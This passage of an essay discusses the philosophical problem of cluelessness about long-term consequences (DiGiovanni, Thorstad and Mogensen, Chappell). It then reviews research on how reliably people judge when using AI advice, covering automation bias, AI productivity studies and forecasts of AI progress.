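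Tiny chances matter in this calculation because so many people may live in the future. Thorstad and Mogensen cite an estimate by Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If they are right that long-term effects make up most of the expected value of most acts, then most of the value of an everyday act such as getting up early lies in effects that nobody can predict, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

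One response is that unknown effects cancel out. Helping an elderly woman across the road may hold up traffic, change which children the delayed drivers conceive, and lead to the birth of a dictator. But it could just as easily prevent a dictator's birth, and nobody has any reason to expect one more than the other. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks the helper can ignore these effects.

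She distinguishes it from complex cluelessness, in which people have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Her main example is paying for bed nets that protect against malaria. The nets save lives, but they may also affect the size of future populations, with good and bad results that are hard to compare. Thorstad and Mogensen point out that such considerations would balance exactly only by an extraordinary coincidence.

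DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, uses this problem to argue for a radical conclusion about impartial altruism, which means caring about everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. The argument runs as follows:

1. To prefer act A to act B on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems good by some rule of thumb.
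2. If a person's grasp of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no reason to expect the idealised self to rate A higher than B, lower or the same.
3. For any two acts, people's grasp of the total consequences is that coarse.
4. So nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other.

The third premise relies on unawareness, which means not having conceived of some possible consequences. DiGiovanni also counts consequences that people have conceived of only vaguely. One of his examples of such a vague consequence is "misaligned AI takes over", in which an AI system with goals its makers did not intend gains control of the world. The AI could turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it could leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. These outcomes differ enormously in value, and each covers countless different futures.

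DiGiovanni says that people who accept this conclusion can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. For instance, a doctor can treat a patient because the patient is ill, without any view about how the treatment will affect the next billion years. But if DiGiovanni is right, the doctor can't say that treating the patient makes the world better overall.

### Why a range of probabilities may give no ranking

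Suppose an act ends well, with a value of +100, or badly, with a value of −100, while doing nothing has a value of 0. If *p* is the probability that the act ends well, its expected value is

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100

A person who can't settle on one value of *p* may still be able to give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability.

| Probability that the act ends well | Expected value | Compared with doing nothing |
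|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.53 | +6 | Better |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | Equal |
| 0.51 to 0.7 | +2 to +40 | Better |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −40 to +40 | No ranking |

The third row shows that even a wide range can settle whether to act. In the last row, the act is better than doing nothing for some values of *p* and worse for others, and the person has no grounds for choosing among those values.

Having no ranking differs from being indifferent. Suppose the act also brings a small, certain benefit worth 1. With a probability of exactly 0.5, the act's expected value rises from 0 to +1, so the person should act. With the wide range of probabilities, the expected value ranges from −39 to +41, which still gives no ranking. Suspending judgement therefore differs from giving each outcome a 50% chance.

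DiGiovanni (2025) sets out the full version of this method in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. The method splits each vague outcome into more specific ones, gives each a value and uses a set of probability assignments. One assignment might give the paperclips an 80% chance and the 1% reserve a 20% chance, while another reverses the figures. One act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every assignment.

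This rule can rank two acts even when their ranges overlap. If act A's range is −40 to +40, and act B has all the same consequences but also wastes 10 units of value, B's range is −50 to +30. A is 10 better whatever the probability, so the rule ranks A first.

DiGiovanni applies the method to research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad goals. The research could prevent an AI takeover, or it could make AI companies complacent. He puts its effect on the probability of a takeover followed by space colonisation at between −2 and +1 percentage points. He admits that he made up the numbers, and says that this is the point, because nobody has the evidence to narrow them down. The example shows how wide ranges would prevent a ranking, but it can't show that the real ranges are as wide, because its own are made up.

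His argument for wide ranges is that people can't tell how the possibilities they have thought of differ from the ones they have missed. For example, an advocate for the welfare of AI systems might realise that public sympathy for such systems could help a dangerous one take over. Should the advocate then expect most of the undiscovered consequences to be bad too? People who want to act may be better at thinking of reasons to act, while timid people may think of more dangers. Everyone tends to notice possibilities they find interesting.

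Robi Rahman objected in a comment on DiGiovanni's summary that people can correct their estimates and act if a discovery shows which way the estimates are biased. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and doesn't determine an overall correction. That answers the objection if the evidence is that mixed. But some discoveries point mainly one way, and his reply then works only if the rest of the evidence is unclear enough to leave the overall correction undetermined.

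A standard objection to leaving options unranked is that it lets other people take advantage. Suppose someone can't rank A and B, and owns A+, a slightly improved version of A. They might swap A+ for B, since neither is better, and later swap B for A. They would end up with A, which is worse than the A+ they started with. DiGiovanni replies that the objection assumes people must ignore their earlier choices when they make later ones. Someone who remembers giving up A+ can refuse the second swap. This seems right, though it requires them to keep track of their past choices.

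### Choosing how to decide

People whose probabilities are imprecise still have to act, and Thorstad and Mogensen find fault with every decision rule they consider. A liberal rule permits any act that is best under at least one assignment of probabilities. It would let a person go to work, but it would also let them spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park, because some assignment makes that best for the distant future. A conservative rule permits an act only if it is best under every assignment, so it would usually permit nothing. The Hurwicz rule scores an act by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expected values, so the values in between make no difference.

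DiGiovanni could avoid the pigeon problem by saying that compassion forbids poisoning the pigeons. That is sensible, but it relies on a reason other than the total consequences.

Thorstad and Mogensen suggest asking how a person should decide, instead of which act is best. These questions can have different answers. An investor who buys the best available shares because mysterious voices recommended them has made the right purchase but decided irrationally. Thorstad and Mogensen think that it is often clear how people should decide even when nobody knows what they should do, and they give three examples:

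- Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence, compare many options and build detailed models of any effects on the distant future.
- Someone with $500 should leave the choice to a better-equipped organisation if possible, and otherwise make a quicker and rougher comparison.
- Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and think only about the immediate effects.

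They defend the simpler procedures in two ways. The first is that deliberation takes time. Modelling how getting up early would affect the future of civilisation, for example, would take several years, far longer than someone has to decide when to get up for work.

The second is that simpler procedures can predict better, because of the trade-off between bias and variance. They expect this to matter especially for the distant future, because forecasts of it need many inputs, most of which are guesses.

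In *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni replies that this trade-off is irrelevant when the problem is that the model itself is wrong. The earlier forecasts of Monday hospital arrivals show how this can happen. The crude rule had the smaller error, 5 against 9, although its forecasts were two patients too low on average.

Suppose that something neither analyst has thought of brings in 30 more patients. The flexible model's error becomes 30² + 9 = 909 and the crude rule's becomes 32² + 1 = 1,025, so the crude rule is now worse. If the unknown factor instead keeps 30 patients away, the crude rule's error is 28² + 1 = 785, which is still below the flexible model's 909. Knowing that the crude rule has less variance doesn't help the analysts choose between the two unless they also know whether the missing factor raises or lowers the number of patients.

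The formula for bias and variance still holds in this example, because the missing factor counts as bias. But people can estimate bias only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Thorstad and Mogensen raise this difficulty themselves. The usual methods for testing a model require observations of what it predicts, and nobody has observed the long-term effects of getting up early.

Their first defence survives this objection. A person can reasonably decide when to get up without modelling the next billion years, because the modelling would take too long and probably reveal nothing. That makes the quick decision sensible and blameless, but it gives them no reason to think that getting up will make the world better overall, which is the judgement DiGiovanni rejects.

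DiGiovanni also doubts that people can tell which ways of deciding are effective for the distant future. This is a weak objection to the example of the person in bed but a stronger one to the example of the billionaire. If nobody can test the billionaire's detailed models, the case for building them is far less clear than Thorstad and Mogensen suggest.

### Acting on a best guess

Many people reply that anyone who must choose should make the best estimate they can and act on it. DiGiovanni quotes Nate Soares, who imagines a game in which a player must pick a precise minute at gunpoint. The player can't justify that much precision but should still choose as well as possible. On this view, a person should act as if they had precise probabilities, even if they never write any down. John Broome similarly advises people to keep using expected values when dealing with climate change and do their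 best with the numbers.

This always produces a decision and makes it easier to keep choices consistent. But as Binmore pointed out in criticizing Savage, consistent beliefs can be badly wrong. In the table above, a person who settles on 0.53 gets +6 and acts, while one who settles on 0.47 gets −6 and doesn't. If the evidence supports nothing more definite than a range of 0.3 to 0.7, the result only reflects which number the person happened to pick.

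Thorstad and Mogensen give a more extreme example. Someone might think getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of preventing a future catastrophe, and sleeping in has a 10⁻¹⁴ probability of preventing a similar one. By precise calculation they should stay in bed, even though nobody can tell such tiny probabilities apart.

A more modest reply is that people's guesses need only be slightly better than chance. The forecaster Gregory Lewis points to the track record of people who forecast hard geopolitical questions, and suggests that similar thinking should help in judging which acts do more good. If so, the lower end of the range rises above 0.5, as in the third row of the table, and the act can be ranked.

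DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence of success on such questions. A forecaster finds out within months whether a war has ended, but nobody finds out whether ending it did more good than harm over all of time. The forecasting record is some evidence about human judgement in general. How far that evidence extends to judgements about total consequences is itself a matter of judgement, and people's answers will probably reflect what they already thought.

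In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell (2026) compares cluelessness to radical scepticism, the view that people can't know whether the external world or the past exists. Logic alone can't force a radical sceptic to give up that view, but others can reasonably keep their beliefs. Chappell's slogan is "use your best judgment, don't suspend it!" He accepts that it is often extremely hard to tell which act is best, but he objects to the much stronger claim that no one could realistically form a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated.

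He also argues that DiGiovanni confuses the question of how to arrive at a particular probability without being arbitrary with the question of which probability the evidence supports. The second may have a precise answer even if nobody can describe a method for finding it. Mathematicians sometimes rightly suspect that a conjecture is true long before they can prove it. But they can later check their hunches against proofs and learn which ones to trust. Even if the evidence supports an exact probability that an act will improve the whole future, that won't help people who can't tell when they have found it.

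Chappell's broadest argument is that people should be more confident that DiGiovanni's conclusion is false than that all of his premises are true. Someone who is 80% sure of each of three independent premises should be about 51% sure that all three are true. The conclusion implies there is no impartial reason to prefer avoiding a nuclear war to starting one, and most people are far more than 51% sure that this is wrong.

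One commenter replied by inventing Anti-Richard, a double of Richard Chappell who knows the same facts but judges that a nuclear war would be good overall. The survivors might become more peaceful, for example, or aliens with better values might replace humanity. If Chappell may trust his own judgement because it seems right to him, Anti-Richard may do the same. The commenter asked why anyone should trust either of them more than a coin toss.

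Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can settle this, just as none can settle whether to expect the future to resemble the past, so people have to examine the claims and decide which are more credible. The commenter replied that there is a reason to trust the usual judgement about jumping off cliffs, because people who thought it was safe died. No comparable process, the commenter said, has tested anyone's judgement about the total consequences of nuclear war.

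Chappell is right that an opponent's disagreement doesn't oblige anyone to give up a belief, since somebody could invent an opponent for any belief. But the example still shows how little evidence either side has about the whole future. The commenter also suggested that people may be sure nuclear war is bad for reasons unrelated to its total consequences. That is plausible, since most people horrified by nuclear war are presumably thinking of those it would kill. Their horror gives them excellent grounds for trying to prevent one, but it is weak evidence about how a war would affect the next billion years.

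### Reasons that do not depend on the total

In another argument, Chappell accepts that people can't compare total consequences but denies that they need to. If someone can save a child, the child's life is a reason to act. Not knowing what will happen in a thousand years gives them no reason to let the child die, so they should save the child unless there are competing reasons.

He supports this with an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. One bag contains a ticket for an Alpine holiday and another a ticket for a beach holiday, and you don't know which is which. You can't rank the two holidays, and adding $20 to either would not change that. If someone then puts $20 in the right-hand bag, you should clearly choose that bag, even though you know that if you looked inside both, you would no longer think either was better.

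The example works because you have no reason to expect a particular ticket in either bag. Suppose the Alpine holiday could be worth anywhere from $100 less than the beach holiday to $100 more, and let *p* be the probability that it is in the right-hand bag. The right-hand bag's advantage over the other is

20 + (2*p* − 1) × (Alpine value − beach value)

At *p* = 0.5, the second part is zero and the advantage is $20 however much the holidays are worth. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the advantage ranges from −$20 to +$60, and DiGiovanni's rule gives no ranking. Hare's example therefore fits cases of simple cluelessness well, such as helping someone across the road. It is less helpful for malaria nets, because people have reasons to expect different long-term effects from buying them and not buying them.

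Chappell says that when people can see several considerations but don't know how to weigh them, the answer becomes a judgement call. To guide such calls, he proposes a value correlation thesis, that acts with good visible effects are more likely to turn out well than badly in the long run. Saving lives and helping people pursue their own goals should usually have good effects later, though there will be many exceptions.

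If the thesis is true, it solves much of the problem. Suppose an act has a visible benefit of 1 and unseen effects worth either +100 or −100. Its expected value is positive whenever the unseen effects have more than a 49.5% chance of being good, so even a very weak correlation would be enough.

The commenter objected that the thesis is one consideration among many, since saving a human life also leads to more people eating farmed animals, whose suffering might outweigh the direct benefit. Chappell presents the thesis only as a reasonable starting point. It is plausible over decades, and researchers can partly check it by finding out whether children who escaped malaria grew up healthier and better educated. But over millions of years, it rests on the same untested judgement as the claims it is meant to support.

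The claim that the known reason wins does not depend on the thesis. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* also rejects DiGiovanni's first premise, arguing that impartial reasons need not come from an estimate of the world's total welfare. DiGiovanni objects that there is no principled way to decide which effects to count. An aid worker might count the children saved from malaria but leave out the animals those children will later eat, though both effects are foreseeable.

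This objection shows that setting aside unknown effects doesn't produce a complete theory of what to do. Even so, the aid worker has a good reason to hand out the nets, since children will otherwise die. They can act on that reason without claiming that the nets improve the whole future, as long as they take seriously the other effects they can foresee.

### How far the uncertainty reaches

*a case for ignoring unawareness 1* begins with the pragmatic response that if DiGiovanni is right, people have no good reason to choose one act over another, so they may as well assume he is wrong. But it finds DiGiovanni's answer convincing. If impartial altruism offers no guidance but honesty and compassion do, his argument is a reason to follow honesty and compassion.

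DiGiovanni adds that it matters which part of his argument fails. Someone who rejects the first premise and sets aside unknown effects should probably focus on helping people in the near term. If, instead, they think we can form a best guess about the whole future, they should look for the act that does best when even the strangest considerations are counted. Ignoring the argument would hide this disagreement.

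DiGiovanni says that people can trust their judgement when they understand how the relevant things work and have often succeeded in similar situations, so his argument need not undermine everyday decisions. Both conditions hold for eating a sandwich, even though the person eating it hasn't thought of every possible consequence and can't prove that something unimagined won't make it fatal. If unimagined dangers often harmed people who ate sandwiches, somebody would have noticed by now.

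*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse for people to trust their best guess. DiGiovanni's test is whether the ranking changes when people fill in the unknown details in different ways, with no grounds for preferring one over another. The test won't produce a sharp line, but most useful distinctions have unclear cases. People can still apply it by varying their assumptions across everything they consider reasonable and checking whether the ranking changes.

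The test will often give a clear answer about the next few years. Whether the nets will reduce malaria deaths next year hardly depends on anyone's assumptions about space colonisation, but whether they will improve the whole future might. DiGiovanni claims that the answer is uncertain whenever we compare the total consequences of two acts, though in a comment he adds "probably". Some caution is appropriate, because a single convincing exception would refute the claim.

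The hospital board can therefore ask which consequences it is responsible for. If its task is to judge how patients will fare over the next few years, it can draw on experience of similar changes, try different assumptions and watch what happens after the vote. It has no such evidence about the effects of its decision a thousand years from now, but judging those effects is not part of its task.

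## How reliable people are when they judge with AI and about AI

When a hospital board draws on its experience of similar changes, it assumes that experience has made its members better judges. Psychologists have tested that assumption in many professions since the 1950s, usually by giving an expert and a statistical formula the same cases and checking which predicted the outcomes more accurately.

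### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl gathered about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with a statistical formula's, on questions such as which students would do well and which prisoners would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one. By 2000, William Grove and colleagues had found 136 such studies. The formula was clearly better in 63, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the other 65 were roughly ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In most of the eight studies where the experts did better, they had information the formula lacked.

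Experts and formulas tied so often that the results hardly show experts are useless. But a formula costs almost nothing to apply, so a tie is a good reason to use the formula.

Robyn Dawes showed how crude the formula can be in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one of his examples, which resembles Dennett's philosophy department, a committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants for graduate study in psychology, and professors later rated the students it had admitted. Dawes compared the committee's ratings with formulas that used only an applicant's test score, earlier grades and the quality of their college.

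| Method | Correlation with professors' later ratings |
|---|---|
| Committee's ratings | 0.19 |
| Formula that imitates the committee | 0.25 |
| Regression, tested on new students | 0.38 |
| Random weights, all in the right direction | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The figures cover only students the committee admitted. This probably lowers the committee's own correlation most, because it had already rejected the applicants it rated lowest.

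The formula in the second row weighs the three facts much as the committee did, but it does so the same way every time. This removes some of the committee's noise, which alone raises the correlation from 0.19 to 0.25. The larger gains in the lower rows came from using different weights, and even random weights were an improvement.

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule it. But people are too quick to think they have found such an exception. When researchers let clinicians overrule a formula, the clinicians generally did worse than the formula alone.

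### When experience teaches people something

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed and ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict outcomes, and the professional must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

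Nurses who care for premature babies can learn to recognise an infection before a blood test shows it, because the signs recur and the test result soon follows. People who pick shares also find out quickly whether the price rose, but the signs they rely on predict very little. Both groups may feel equally confident, so their confidence doesn't show whether they had reliable signs and prompt feedback to learn from.

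A decision to adopt a new AI system meets neither condition well. Developers replace their models every few months, and what people learned about the old model may be wrong about the new one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, gave people eight hours to make a program run faster using one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Someone who had learned which tasks to hand over to Opus 4.6 would have had to learn again for Fable 5.

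Feedback is also poor, because the hospital board will never see how long patients would have waited without the triage system. A nurse who uses the system on every shift gets better feedback, since some of its mistakes become obvious within hours. But the nurse's experience becomes less useful when the supplier updates the system.

### How a chatbot's answers change people's own

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested nearly 1,400 people to see what they do when a chatbot is available but sometimes wrong. They answered seven questions that tempt people into a quick mistake. In the classic example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

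In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

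People consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people would often have reached the same wrong answer unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

People with the chatbot still did better overall. It was wrong about half the time, and midway between 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, which is above the 45.8% that people managed alone. If *r* is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, access to it helps when

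71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*) > 45.8

which is true for any *r* above about 36%. This assumes that people would go on following it at the same rates. On questions as hard as these, then, even a fairly bad adviser can raise the average, and the damage is concentrated on the questions it gets wrong.

Shaw and Nave found that people did not notice when a chatbot made their answers worse. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it. People who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its mistakes.

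The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

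| | Control | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

But accuracy rose more without the chatbot than with its wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the control group and about 19 among people with rewards and feedback. This comparison is rough, since each person answered only one question without the chatbot. It suggests that people thought harder in general, but that wrong advice still cancelled much of the benefit. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and a hospital would find feedback much harder to provide than money.

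### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people decline to answer when they are unsure. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult an AI model. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

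The researchers picked these questions because people rarely write about such details online, so a language model tends to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong, so correct answers from the AI can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". In a later experiment without prizes, people working alone were right on 28% of the questions and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, which is well calibrated. People with AI were right on 10% and rated their confidence at 76.

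Participants did not know that the questions had been chosen so that the model would get them wrong. If a chatbot has usually been right about films, it is fairly reasonable to believe it about one more, so the results don't prove that people were foolish to defer. Because of how the questions were chosen, the results also can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads people in everyday life. Three stronger models often got the same questions right, apart from the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same extent when the AI is usually right. With such an AI, answering more questions could be an improvement.

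Financial incentives helped a little. In another experiment, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Reminding them of this before every question raised the share they declined from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Calculated from the reported rates, the average loss per participant over the six questions was about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with it.

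When the AI's answer appeared on the screen without their asking, as a summary does above search results, people with no money at stake declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw no answer.

### Automation bias among professionals

Radiologists know a lot about mammograms and have good reason to be careful. This gives them some protection against automation bias, though less than one might hope. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

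*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
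|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists too, so the gap between the columns is larger than the harm done by the wrong ones. The 30% error rate was also high. A better product would give doctors fewer wrong suggestions to follow, but it would also give them less reason to look for mistakes. Lost vigilance here means that a doctor knows enough to catch the error but has stopped checking for it.

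*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between errors of commission and errors of omission, two ways a clinician can lose vigilance. A nurse makes an error of commission by sending a patient to the back of the queue because the system ranked them low, despite their grey skin, and an error of omission by failing to call a doctor because no alert appeared. The article also reports a randomised trial in which doctors followed a leading language model's wrong advice, so the problem isn't confined to older software.

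*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times more likely, while wrong advice made participants much less accurate than they were alone. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. People also defer more to AI when its answer is harder to check, and in those cases nobody else is likely to catch the error. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help, and sometimes they increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

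Results from real clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They trained a program to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. The two groups also did not differ significantly in tests ordered, diagnoses or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment, because the researchers did not plant any and doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

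Relying on a system for months may also erode the skill needed to check it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study in which doctors who had got used to AI in colonoscopies performed worse without it. The study was observational, so some other change may explain the result. The hospital board was worried about this effect on its junior doctors.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also rely too little on AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who had a language model as well as their usual resources got a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it would have done much better by submitting its answers.

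Some of the doctors may have asked the AI the wrong things or never shown it the whole case, rather than rejecting its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial found a modest benefit from AI help, and that doctors with training in AI may gain more. The paper's own simulations also produced a sign of over-reliance, so giving doctors more help carries a risk.

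Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. Marcoccia and colleagues cite findings that people also give too little weight to advice from other people, typically moving only about a third of the way towards someone else's estimate when averaging it with their own would be more accurate.

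People saw different things in these experiments than in those on automation bias, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Dietvorst's participants watched the algorithm fail, while the radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions and weren't told when the later ones were wrong. People seem to become too suspicious when they see mistakes and to stay too trusting when they don't, though the task and presentation probably matter too. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback on every question made people more selective without putting them off the chatbot's good answers, but most of a triage system's mistakes stay hidden.

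### Judging what AI does to one's own work

People can misjudge whether AI saves them time. *Does AI really make coding faster?*, by Davison, describes an early 2025 experiment by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers who had worked on the same large projects for years listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They expected AI to reduce the time these tasks took by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

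Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said the study does not explain the gap. One plausible reason is that programmers never see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Waiting for a program to write code may also feel like less work than writing it.

A second METR experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, did not find the earlier slowdown again. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Ten programmers from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

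Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed the tasks where AI saved the most time, and METR thinks the true gains were probably larger.

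The people who refused may have been right about AI, but their own reports are weak evidence. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median answer for how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers can be true, because someone may spend an hour using AI to make a polished chart that they would never have bothered to make before.

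Still, some respondents seem to have exaggerated. Seven gave a figure of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may not be typical.

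Measuring the effect of AI on a whole company is harder still. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's both remained very uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

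In 2026, specialists underestimated AI's effect on a leading laboratory. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The programmers of 2025 had overestimated AI's effect on their own work, so it would be a mistake to correct every estimate in the same direction.

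### Forecasting AI progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have erred more consistently. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

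| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not simply underrate all technology. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually removed. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicts no change, much as Google's flu estimates did no better than last week's figure. The no-change rule must still have been badly wrong about AI.

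The institute now regularly surveys experts and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), it asked 277 experts when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. According to Bazir, they gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. If the 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2030, the experts had given such a result only about a 5% chance by then. This miss would mean little on its own, but there were others.

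The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that began on 20 April 2026. The best AI model could then complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The increase in those first three weeks was more than 80% of what the median expert had expected over eight months.

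Over nine months, panel members raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A single upward revision is not a sign of error, because good forecasters change their minds when they learn something. But a long run of upward revisions would suggest that forecasters were giving too little weight to what they already knew, because if they can predict that their next revision will be upwards, they should make it now.

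Short-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. The two clear errors were again underestimates, but these forecasters plainly expected scores to rise fast.

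Superforecasters have also forecast when AI would overtake them. LEAP asked about this in early 2026, and Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to a summary that called them "bullish" about AI's chances. Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute found likely parity between AI and superforecasters. Parity is not overtaking, but this is another case where events moved quickly.

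### Which errors averaging removes

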